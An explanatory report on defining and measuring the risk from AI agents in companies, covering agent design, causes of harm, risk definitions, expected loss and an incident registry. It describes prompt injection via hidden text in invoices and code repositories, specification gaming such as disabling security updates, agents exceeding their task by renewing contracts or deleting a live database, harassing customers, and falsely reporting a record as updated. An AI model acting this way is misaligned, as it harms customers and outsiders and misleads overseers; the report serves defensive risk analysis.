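# Defining and managing the risk from AI agents deployed in companies

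## What AI agents do in companies and how they can cause harm

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can look up a customer, change their record, and write and send an email. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers, sort IT requests, and move invoices and expense claims between systems. This work requires access to company data and permission to make changes, which also lets agents do damage. Some agents have already deleted data or gone beyond their instructions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of such events, treats them as failures of whole systems, in which a model's behavior combines with the logins, tools and untrusted text around it.

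Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that "agent" has no settled definition and that software agents following fixed rules are an old idea. The newer kind runs on generative AI. The US standards institute, NIST, describes it in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. The company that uses an agent in its own operations is the deployer, as distinct from the model's developer.

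### The parts of an agent

The model is usually a large language model, a program that reads text and predicts what text should come next. On its own, it only produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools, data and execution environment, and turns its text into action. The harness may run on the deployer's machines or on a provider's. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, the harness does not by itself isolate the agent; isolation depends on the environment and the controls around it.

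Tools are functions in other software that the harness can call, such as searching support tickets, posting a reply or running a command. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to outside software. Some agents are instead given access to a browser and desktop, where they can do whatever a person could do at that screen.

An agent's memory stores information from earlier work so that users don't have to repeat it. But a false or malicious entry can affect later tasks, including other users' tasks.

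Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent into other systems. OpenAI recommends giving each task its own token, tied to the person who requested the work. The harness then exchanges that token for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular system and action. A cruder approach is to give several agents one permanent key, but anyone who steals that key can act as a trusted agent. Six government agencies from five countries describe this danger in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

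### How one task runs

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. Any agent follows much the same steps, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the environment and the employee's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one to open the first receipt. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The agent repeats these steps as it reads the amounts, picks categories and submits the claims. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the harness adds the rejection to the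 prompt, and the model may ask the employee whether to fetch the expense policy. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool request. A single request from an employee can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and any text a tool returns can change what the agent does next. The agent's closing message is also separate from its work and may not match it. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the files it changed, whatever it reports at the end. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user asks an agent to add a note to a patient's support ticket and tell the clinic that the record is up to date. The system rejects the note. If the agent still tells the clinic that the record is up to date, it has made a false statement that the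 clinic might act on, and someone who reads only the agent's closing message may not find out.

### Why a valid credential does not settle what is authorized

OpenAI compares an employee, a conventional program and an agent processing the same invoices. Each finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse.

| Situation | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
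| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An approved invoice arrives | Reviews it and submits it | Matches it to set rules and processes it | Interprets the request and processes it with approved tools |
| The subscription is about to lapse | Sees a new commitment and asks a superior | Stops, because its rules do not cover this | May infer that renewing helps the task, and try to pay |
| What sets the limit | An approval policy tied to the person's role | Fixed validation rules | Authority limited to the task, plus an independent approval |

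The agent's attempt to pay for the renewal might pass every technical check, since the vendor is on the approved list, the amount is under the limit and the credential is genuine. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The payment system can check whether the agent is allowed to pay this vendor this amount, but it can't check whether the payment is part of the agent's assigned task unless someone has given it that information too.

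OpenAI's comparison of agents with employees and ordinary programs is right that their limits come from different places. Companies can give an accounts clerk fairly broad access because they also rely on the clerk's sense of the job, and they can let a payment program run unattended because it does only a few things. An agent combines broad access with freedom to choose its own steps. If the limits of its task exist only in its instructions, they hold only as long as the model follows them. However, OpenAI sells agents, and its comparison is an illustration that assumes a rather ideal employee. Real employees sign things they should not, and ordinary programs pay duplicate invoices when nobody wrote a rule against duplicates.

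OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for any new commitment. The deployer then has to write down where the task ends, which it may never have had to do for a human clerk.

### Five causes of harm

The simplest cause of harm is a mistake, without any adversary. The agent may misread the request, pick the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. For example, a clinic might tell its scheduling agent to move Dr. Lee's Friday appointments, and the agent might move those of a different Dr. Lee. The deployer can also be at fault for setting the goal too broadly or not specifying when the agent should stop.

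An agent can also understand its goal and still pursue it by means that nobody authorized. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they force restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. It can be hard to distinguish from a simple mistake. In the subscription renewal, the agent misunderstood its task if it had no way to tell that contracts were off limits, but it used unauthorized means if its instructions excluded them and it went ahead. The difference matters because clearer instructions might prevent the misunderstanding but would do little for an agent that already had them.

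Outsiders can manipulate an agent, most distinctively through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to change what it does. For example, a fraudster could email an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system that reads the file to replace the supplier's bank details. When the agent opens the invoice, the hidden line enters its prompt along with the rest of the text, so the fraudster doesn't need to log in to anything. Sadon and colleagues note that anyone who can write a ticket comment, chat message or document that the agent will later read can plant text in this way.

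The weakness comes from how language models work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model receives its instructions and the supplier's invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between the two. Training a model to give less weight to commands inside documents makes the attack harder. Blocking known phrases helps little, since an attacker can reword them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should assume an attacker could gain access to any tool the agent can use. Anthropic has a commercial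 reason to be more optimistic, but it also acknowledges that its layered defenses are no guarantee.

Planted text can mislead an agent without containing a command. In another task from Sadon and colleagues, a customer falsely states in a support ticket that the company has already approved a 20% credit. An agent that takes this as fact may then confirm the credit in the company's name. Outsiders can also use more conventional methods, such as stealing a credential or tampering with a third-party tool the agent relies on.

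Insiders can misuse an agent to do what they could not do themselves. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent that installs software updates to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write almost anywhere, so it deletes the record of who came through the firewall. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that acts on behalf of someone with low ones. David C applies the same idea to prompt injection and calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Misuse is easier for an insider than for an attacker using prompt injection, because the agent is meant to take requests from employees.

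Failures can also spread between connected agents. If a stock-counting agent misreads 1,200 units as 120, a purchasing agent may order the difference, a payment agent may pay the supplier, and a reporting agent may tell the finance team that demand is up. Only the first agent has made an error, but the others have acted on it. Agents can also work against each other without any initial error. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks them.

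Other lists sort agent risks differently. The six agencies, for instance, group them into privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure and accountability. One advantage of sorting by cause is that it separates the event that started the trouble from the conditions that made it worse. Excessive access is one such condition, since it does no harm by itself but affects how much harm any of the five causes can do. In the agencies' procurement scenario, a company gives one agent wide access to its finance, email and contract systems, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and can use the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action they record. The attacker caused the loss, but its size owes more to the agent's wide access.

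### Six kinds of loss

The same loss can come from quite different causes, which is why a second sorting is useful. All the cases below are hypothetical.

| Loss | With no adversary | With an adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | A clean-up agent deletes a live customer table that looks like a test copy | An employee has an update agent erase the firewall logs |
| Disclosure | A support agent quotes a confidential risk score to the customer it rates | Hidden text in an email makes a mail agent forward recent messages to a stranger |
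| Money paid or committed | An invoice agent renews a contract that nobody approved | Hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment |
| Interrupted service | Two agents hand a task back and forth until the system runs out of capacity | An attacker sends requests that keep the agents busy with useless work |
| Legal breach | A hiring agent screens out older applicants | A manager has an agent delete files that a court ordered the company to keep |
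| Harm to customers or third parties | A scheduling agent gives a patient the wrong date for treatment | A hijacked support agent sends customers to a fake payment page |

These categories overlap. If an agent emails a patient's file to the wrong person, that one event is a disclosure, probably a legal breach, and a harm to the patient. Anyone counting events by type of loss could therefore mistakenly count it three times.

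The losses also differ in how reversible they are. A deployer with a good backup can restore a table, and an agent that booked the wrong meeting can rebook it. But a signed contract creates obligations to someone else, and a customer keeps any email the agent sends. Disclosure is a harder case because it may not visibly change any system. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the replies disclose, but the agent has still read the sensitive records, and they may leak some other way.

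### Who is harmed besides the deployer

The patient with the wrong date, the older job applicant and the customer on the fake payment page in these examples never chose to deal with an agent. Suppliers can also lose business when a purchasing agent is biased. NIST asks specifically how companies manage an agent's dealings with people who are not using it.

Agents can also harm other companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly configured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another firm's service. In the paper's other example, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassing customers. Those customers know which company is contacting them, but the firm with the overloaded service may not know whose agent is sending the requests. The provider that hosts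 the model has logs tied to an account, but it cannot easily match an outsider's complaint to a particular session.

OpenAI holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This is of little use to a firm overwhelmed by someone else's agent until it learns who deployed it. Meanwhile, the deployer's own records may show only a price monitor working normally.

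## How to define the risk so that it can be measured

If a company's price monitor overloads another firm's service, the loss it causes may not appear in the company's own accounts. Whether that loss counts toward the company's risk depends on how "risk" is defined, and specialists have never agreed on a definition. Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define the word. After four years the committee gave up and suggested that authors choose and explain their own definitions.

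Deployers should consider practicality when choosing between definitions of risk, because they require different data. Some need a probability for everything that could go wrong, some also need a monetary value for every kind of harm, and a few need no probabilities.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the most general of the common definitions. They ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The three answers form a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

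R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

For an invoice agent, one triplet (with invented figures) could be a wrong payment of $800 that happens ten times a month. Another could be a hidden instruction that diverts $2 million to a fraudster, with a 0.4% chance in any month. Kaplan and Garrick rank the scenarios by damage and add up the likelihoods, starting from the worst. This gives the chance of losing a given amount or more, which they plot as a "risk curve".

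Kaplan and Garrick's "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" objects to the common formula "probability times consequence", because multiplying can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. It prefers to define risk as probability *and* consequence. Kaplan later advised starting with a written description of the "as-planned" scenario, where everything goes right. This is harder for an agent than for a power plant, since nobody lays out an agent's steps in advance, but a deployer can still write down the intended result and the limits on how the agent may reach it.

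Standards bodies use shorter definitions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability has three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the invoice agent, these would be roughly how many invoices it handles, how often it gets one wrong, and how often somebody stops the payment in time, all of which a company could count.

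Guide 51 is less helpful on what counts as harm. It was written with physical products in mind, so it lists injury to people and damage to property or the environment. A leaked customer file or a contract that an agent signed by mistake doesn't obviously fit. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework that the institute is now revising, has a similar formula but covers harm to individuals, groups, organizations and society. A deployer could reasonably take the list of harms from NIST and the breakdown of probability from Guide 51.

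### Hazards, threats and failures

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, criticizes AI researchers for using several safety terms interchangeably. It defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and a threat as a hazard that comes from an adversary or other outside source. A failure is a system's inability to do what it should, or to do it within set limits. The term "risk" applies only once someone has judged how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

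Suppose an invoice agent reads email from strangers and can change suppliers' bank details. That combination is a hazard even if nothing has ever gone wrong. A fraudster who plants instructions in an invoice is a threat. If the agent follows those instructions and changes the details, that is a failure. The company may still avoid a loss if an employee phones the supplier before paying.

Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for a rowboat and a liner, but the rowboat's passengers run a much greater risk. In their notation, a hazard consists of a scenario and its damage, without the likelihood. By that definition, most published lists of "agent risks" are lists of hazards, including the causes and losses from the previous section. A company can use these lists to decide what to look for, but without likelihoods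 it can't decide what to fix first.

Test scores also don't measure risk on their own. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's capabilities are a source of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk estimate. To get from the score to the estimate, someone has to trace how the model's behavior could lead to actual harm, including who might attack and what might prevent the harm.

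### Why a system that does what was intended can still be unsafe

Khlaaf mainly objects to the way many AI developers use the word "safety". They use it to mean that a system behaves as people intended, which they also call alignment. Engineers would call that meeting a requirement. To engineers, safety means that the system doesn't harm its surroundings, and intended behavior can itself cause harm.

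Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than a set amount. A car that always reaches its lane by cutting people off meets the first requirement but not the second. The agent that Chocron and colleagues imagined likewise reduced cancellations, as the company had asked, but did so by harassing customers.

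Khlaaf's distinction mostly disappears if "intended" covers everything the company would object to on reflection, because the agent's harassment was then not intended. But no company can write all of that down, and it can only test the agent against the instructions it did write. Khlaaf also expects complex systems to produce unforeseen harms even under well-meant specifications, so a company would still need to look for harms separately.

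A company that tracks only how often its agent completes tasks correctly would record the harassment as a success. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorize an AI system, therefore separates harm that follows a failure from harm that comes from intended behavior or misuse. Srivastava has not yet tested the method on real deployments, but a company can make this distinction without using the rest of the method.

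### Expected loss

Despite Kaplan and Garrick's objection, multiplying is popular because it gives a single figure that a company can put in a budget. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as expected harm, where *L* is the size of the loss from an outcome and *p* its probability:

R = Σ p × L, added up over all outcomes

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, describes this expected value as one of several ways to summarize a set of scenarios. When the losses are in money, the expected value is usually expressed in euros or dollars per year.

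For harm that follows a failure, Srivastava splits the expected loss into three factors:

expected loss per task = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

In a hypothetical company, an AI agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A payment check stops 90 of those 100 errors, and the other ten go through at a loss of $800 each. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $800, or $0.80 per invoice, which comes to $8,000 a month. Halving the agent's error rate would halve that loss, and so would improving the check to stop 95 of the 100 errors. The company would need different evidence for each. It can measure the error rate by running ordinary invoices through the agent, but to measure the check it has to feed in wrong payments and count how many get through.

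If the company doubles the number of invoices, the monthly loss doubles to $16,000, but the loss per invoice stays the same because the agent is no worse at its job. A company can't tell from total losses alone whether an agent is improving. It also needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur.

Long tasks add a complication. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the chance of at least one harmful action in a task of *T* steps, where *h* is the chance at each step:

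P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action, a task of 100 steps has about a 9.5% chance of at least one, and a task of 200 steps has about an 18% chance. The paper describes this growth as faster than linear, but under its formula, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the chance. An agent that works longer before anyone reviews it still has more opportunities to do harm. The formula also assumes that every step is equally dangerous, which is doubtful when the agent only reads files in most steps and sends money in a few.

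The same paper multiplies this probability by a severity and a "blast radius" to get expected harm, and it acknowledges a weakness in this method. A capable attacker deletes logs and works faster than the people repairing the damage, so the largest losses are also the hardest to reverse. A company that multiplies average severity by average blast radius would therefore underestimate the expected harm.

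### Two agents with the same expected loss

Now suppose that Agent B almost never makes a wrong payment but has a 0.4% chance each month of losing $2 million. Its expected loss is 0.004 × $2 million, or $8,000 a month, the same as Agent A's. Most finance directors would still prefer Agent A, because its loss is a predictable cost of doing business, whereas Agent B could bankrupt a small company.

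Measures of the tail, meaning rare and very large losses, distinguish the two agents. Value-at-risk at 99% is the loss that a company does not exceed in 99% of months. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 1% of months. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify enterprise agents for deployment, uses CVaR. The table below compares the agents on both measures and includes a version in which the agent can't lose more than $50,000 before someone else has to approve further action. The figures are illustrative and assume that Agent A makes exactly ten wrong payments every month.

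| Monthly figure | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | 10 wrong payments of $800 each | 0.4% chance of losing $2 million |
| Expected loss | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Value-at-risk at 99% | $8,000 | $0 |
| CVaR at 99% | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected loss with a $50,000 cap | $8,000 | $200 |
| CVaR at 99% with a $50,000 cap | $8,000 | $20,000 |

Agent B's value-at-risk at the 99% level is zero, because it loses money in fewer than 1% of months. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) includes the loss because it averages the worst 1% of months. That 1% consists of 0.4% with a $2 million loss and 0.6% with no loss, so the CVaR is $800,000.

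A company would rarely have the data to calculate this. Agent B would go a year without a loss about 95% of the time, and five years about 79% of the time, so its record would usually show no losses. *READY or Not* acknowledges that estimates of the tail are weak when few observations fall in it. It recommends that companies report how many observations the estimate rests on, fix the loss measure and the acceptable limit before looking at the results, and state any assumed success rate for human review alongside the figures that depend on it. These rules are sensible and help companies report a weak estimate honestly, but the estimate remains weak.

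*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring agents, warns that rare but severe events could come to account for most of the expected loss unless there are serious efforts to control them. Even the average loss would then be hard to estimate, because most companies have never seen such events.

### Limiting severity without knowing the probability

The cap in the table works even if nobody knows the 0.4% figure. OpenAI proposes three similar measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface covers what the agent can read or connect to, what it can do there, and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with all enforced safeguards in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

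OpenAI's example of a coding agent shows how reachable surface, maximum completed effect and effective blast radius differ. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a private code repository, where someone has planted instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The reachable surface includes the repository, the approved tests, and whatever the agent can contact over the network. The repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent can propose a fix but can't merge it into the main code. Its maximum completed effect on the product is therefore a bad proposal, which a developer would have to accept before it changed the code. The effective blast radius is wider, since the agent can waste people's time and could also leak the private code if the company hasn't restricted its network access.

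A deployer can work out much of this from permissions and settings before the agent starts work, instead of waiting for losses. OpenAI also suggests rating an actual incident's severity by its effective blast radius and completed effect, including what changed, what is still running, and whether other deployments are exposed.

OpenAI defines effective blast radius inconsistently, once as the harm that is still "possible" and once as the "plausible" harm that remains. Almost anything is possible, but somebody has to judge what is plausible, which brings likelihood back into the measure. The measure also depends on the safeguards working. Srivastava would credit a safeguard only after someone has shown that it holds up under realistic failure, and would classify a system by the harm it could do without its safeguards. An agent that could transfer $2 million would then get the stricter treatment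 even if a cap normally stops it at $50,000. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since a company can use the harm before safeguards to decide how much testing an agent needs and the harm after them to describe what is left.

If a cap applies to each payment, an agent can still lose $2 million by making 40 payments of $50,000 before anyone checks. To limit the maximum completed effect, the cap has to cover the total between one independent decision and the next. Even then, it does not reduce Agent A's losses, which are all far below the cap. Reducing those requires fewer errors or better checks.

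### When nobody knows the likelihood

Khlaaf calls estimating the failure probabilities of AI systems an open problem. Engineers know how often a valve fails because valves wear out at random and they have recorded many failures. Failure probabilities are harder to estimate for software, because it fails from specific design flaws, every time the conditions that trigger them occur. They are harder still to estimate for an AI model, because its designers choose how it learns but not what it learns.

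Companies can measure the rate of everyday mistakes. A company that runs 10,000 invoices a month through Agent A can count the wrong payments, and the rate will be useful as long as the agent and the invoices stay much the same. Past rates are much less reliable for rare events and attacks. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn, so an attacker whose first hundred phishing attempts failed can use what they learned in the next one. A success rate from last year's attempts would therefore understate the danger.

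Kaplan and Garrick deal with missing data by separating frequency from probability. Frequency is how often something happens over many trials, while probability is how confident someone should be, given the evidence. A company can then state how confident it is about a frequency, for instance that it is 90% confident Agent B causes its big loss in no more than 1% of months. They argue that people need probabilities precisely when data is scarce. Touzet and colleagues describe methods for making these estimates, including structured questioning of experts and simulations that run thousands of trials over a range of assumptions. They also warn that people trust numbers too readily, especially precise ones.

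Kaplan and Garrick include a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. None of these scenarios has happened yet, and the more experience accumulates without one, the lower their estimated probability. This reasoning makes some sense for reactors, because many similar plants have run for years. It is much weaker for agents, because a new model, tool or permission can make earlier experience a poor guide. Khlaaf would narrow the problem by assessing a system only for stated operating conditions, called its operational design domain.

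The company can also make the unknown number matter less. If the experts can't agree whether Agent B's monthly chance is 0.04% or 4%, its expected loss is between $800 and $80,000 a month, which is too wide to plan around. With the $50,000 cap, the range is $20 to $2,000 a month. The experts still disagree by a factor of 100, but the company may no longer need to resolve the disagreement.

### Harms with no agreed price

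Calculating expected loss requires putting every harm on a single scale. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that to use their method, someone must first specify the loss from each outcome. This is easy enough for a wrong payment, but the harm done by a hiring agent that screens out older applicants has no market price.

The EU AI Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, but applies the definition to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that "probability", "severity" and "combination" are all open to interpretation, and that the European Commission has not set out a method for calculating risk. Even the probability depends on which event is being measured. If a hiring agent has a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each applicant, the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one of 5,000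 applicants is above 99%.

Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first, so that a low probability can't easily excuse a grave harm. They worry about "risk hacking", in which companies that choose their own method pick one that puts their system in a less regulated class. This worry seems reasonable for risk measurement inside companies too, where the team that wants to launch an agent may also estimate its risk.

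Because some harms have no price, Srivastava has companies record harms in separate categories, such as financial loss, privacy and discrimination, instead of adding them up. For each harm, the company records its severity, reach, duration and reversibility. It can then estimate the chance that a harm reaches a stated level, such as the disclosure of more than 1,000 medical records, rather than an average in dollars. Kaplan and Garrick likewise allow damage to have several dimensions.

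There is still a case for putting prices on harms. A company that leaves a harm out of the total may end up treating it as zero, and without a common scale it can't tell whether spending $100,000 on privacy would do more good than spending it on payment checks. But the prices companies can find are usually their own costs, such as fines and settlements. If few rejected applicants ever learn what happened, the expected settlement will be much smaller than the harm to them. Recording each kind of harm separately avoids that mistake, but it may leave no clear ranking between two agents. Kaplan and Garrick accept this, and note that combining different risks into a single number loses a great deal of information.

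### Losses that fall on outsiders

The formula for expected loss doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose four of Agent A's ten wrong payments each month are underpayments to suppliers who don't notice. The deployer loses $4,800, the suppliers lose $3,200, and the deployer's accounts look $3,200 better than they should. A company that measures risk from its own accounts would have a reason to leave those four errors uncorrected.

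Some definitions of risk make harm to outsiders easier to overlook. Touzet and colleagues contrast Guide 51, which covers harm to users and others, with ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in organizations that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. If a company's objectives don't include its suppliers' finances, the underpayments hardly count as a risk under that definition. NIST counts harm to outsiders as harm but bases the acceptable level of risk partly on the organization's willingness to bear it, which is a questionable test when other people bear the risk.

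Outsiders also can't be relied on to report risks, because they may not know about them. Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have seen no risk in reaching for his mail, because he didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. A supplier who doesn't know that an agent handles its invoices is in much the same position.

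The simplest fix is to add a column that records who would suffer the harm in each scenario, alongside the size of the harm. The company then reports its own losses separately from other people's. Measuring other people's losses takes some work, because the company's systems mostly don't record them unless somebody complains. The company might, for example, check a sample of payments against the suppliers' own records.

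### Whether to subtract the benefits

Companies use agents because they expect to gain from them, so perhaps the risk should be measured net of that gain. In ISO 31000, the effects of uncertainty can be positive, and NIST also notes that an AI system's impacts can be positive, negative or both. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) examines when an agent is worth using once the company has priced its losses. If Agent A saves $20,000 a month in staff time and causes $8,000 in losses, the company is $12,000 better off. A measure that shows only the $8,000 could lead the company to reject a useful system.

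Kaplan and Garrick agree that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. But they compare costs, benefits and risks separately. They also consider a risk unacceptable if the company could reduce it at small cost, a condition that a net figure would hide. If the cap on Agent B costs $500 a month in extra approvals and removes $7,800 of expected loss, running Agent B without the cap is a mistake, however much money the agent makes.

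Netting gains against losses is worst when they go to different people. The underpaid suppliers get none of the company's $20,000 in savings. Touzet and colleagues note that many experts dislike including gains in the definition of risk. ISO/IEC has a better definition, which covers only harm and leaves cost and usefulness to the later decision about how much risk is tolerable. The benefits can still weigh heavily in that decision, but they don't make the harm look smaller than it is.

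### Whether to compare the agent with the people it replaces

If clerks made 15 wrong payments a month at $800 each, they cost the company $12,000 a month, and Agent A has cut that loss by a third, to $8,000. Judging the agent only by the $8,000 would be unfair, and going back to the clerks would increase the loss. For this reason, Srivastava asks for harm to be measured against a stated alternative. Kaplan and Garrick made a similar point about nuclear power. They agreed with critics that no analysis could list every possible accident, but replied that this was equally true of whatever people would build instead.

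NIST accepts the need for a human baseline but warns that one is hard to set up, because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently. Many companies have never counted their clerks' errors, so they may have to guess the baseline. The amount of work may also change. Agent A makes 10 errors a month in 10,000 invoices, a rate of 0.1%. If the clerks made their 15 errors a month in 5,000 invoices, their rate was 0.3%, and the improvement is larger than the drop from 15 errors to 10. If they handled 20,000 invoices, their rate was 0.075% and the agent is worse.

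Agents and clerks can also make different kinds of errors. White text on a white background could mislead an agent but not a clerk, who would never see it, and a clerk is unlikely to misread 500 invoices in the same way in one morning. An agent could therefore do better than the clerks on average and still have a worst case that the clerks did not. The old process is not always the right comparison, since the company might instead use ordinary software with fixed rules, or the same agent with a lower cap. The comparison is most useful when the company lists, for the agent and each alternative, the expected loss, the worst plausible loss and who would bear it.

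## What incident records show

To estimate how likely its agents are to cause a loss, and how bad that loss could be, a company might start with the losses agents have already caused. Several groups collect public reports of these losses. The most detailed collection for agents is *The Agent Incident Registry*, which by September 2026 contained 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. It is a good source on how agents fail, but it can't show how often they do.

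### How the registry works

The registry's curators searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, court records, academic demonstrations and the press. They found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record required a retrievable web page and a verbatim quotation from it that established the event, and the curators set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. A quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, and 30 of the admitted records rest on secondary reporting.

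The most important label on each record is whether a real party suffered the harm ("realized") or it was only demonstrated. Without this label, a count of incidents would give both kinds equal weight. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, leak data without the user clicking on the message. The paper's title calls the attack a "real-world exploit", but the paper documented no harm to any customer, so the curators coded it as demonstrated. A month later, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, which was realized harm.

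The curators also record how each event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

Mistakes that harm nobody rarely become public, which is why most of the mistakes in the registry (87 of 92, or 95%) caused harm. That percentage can't be applied to all the mistakes agents make. Most responsible disclosures involve no harm, because researchers usually report a flaw before anyone has exploited it.

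Another label records who acted. In 380 records the agent acted, in 69 the AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on what the AI produced. Amazon describes an outage on its shopping site in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Under the registry's rules, this outage would count as a person acting on AI output, which is a different problem from an agent making the change itself.

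The registry's main figures cover the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. Attacks accounted for 44 of the 81, failures with no adversary for 34, and disclosures or demonstrations for three. The number of failures with no adversary is much smaller here than in the full registry because 44 of the full registry's 92 records of such failures involve physical machines that don't run on generative AI. For a company that uses software agents, the relevant figure is 34 harmful failures with no adversary out of 38. Defending only against attackers would therefore still leave out a large part of the problem.

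One curator assigned or settled all the labels. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people working independently would have coded the events the same way. The curators marked who acted as debatable in 113 records. Their employer, Anaconda, sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

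### Why 24% is not a failure rate

In the registry, 24% of the 336 records involve realized harm, but this share depends on how many harmless demonstrations researchers publish. Another 100 would lower it to 19% without making any agent safer. A single security research site already accounts for 75 of the records, none of them with realized harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

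Calculating a failure rate also requires data on how much agents are used, which no incident collection has. The curators compare their registry to NASA's collection of voluntary aviation safety reports, which NASA says can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

The registry also lacks good data on severity. Sources report financial losses too rarely for the curators to analyze them, and none of the 487 records has usable information on how much access the agent's tools had. In 390 records, it is unclear from the source whether a safeguard worked. A company therefore can't use the registry to draw Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve.

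The registry also appears to show that autonomy is dangerous. The share of records with realized harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for copilots that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The picture changes when events in real use are separated from disclosures and demonstrations:

| Level of autonomy | Realized harm, all records | Attacks and failures in real use | Disclosures and demonstrations |
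| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Copilot that needs approval | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

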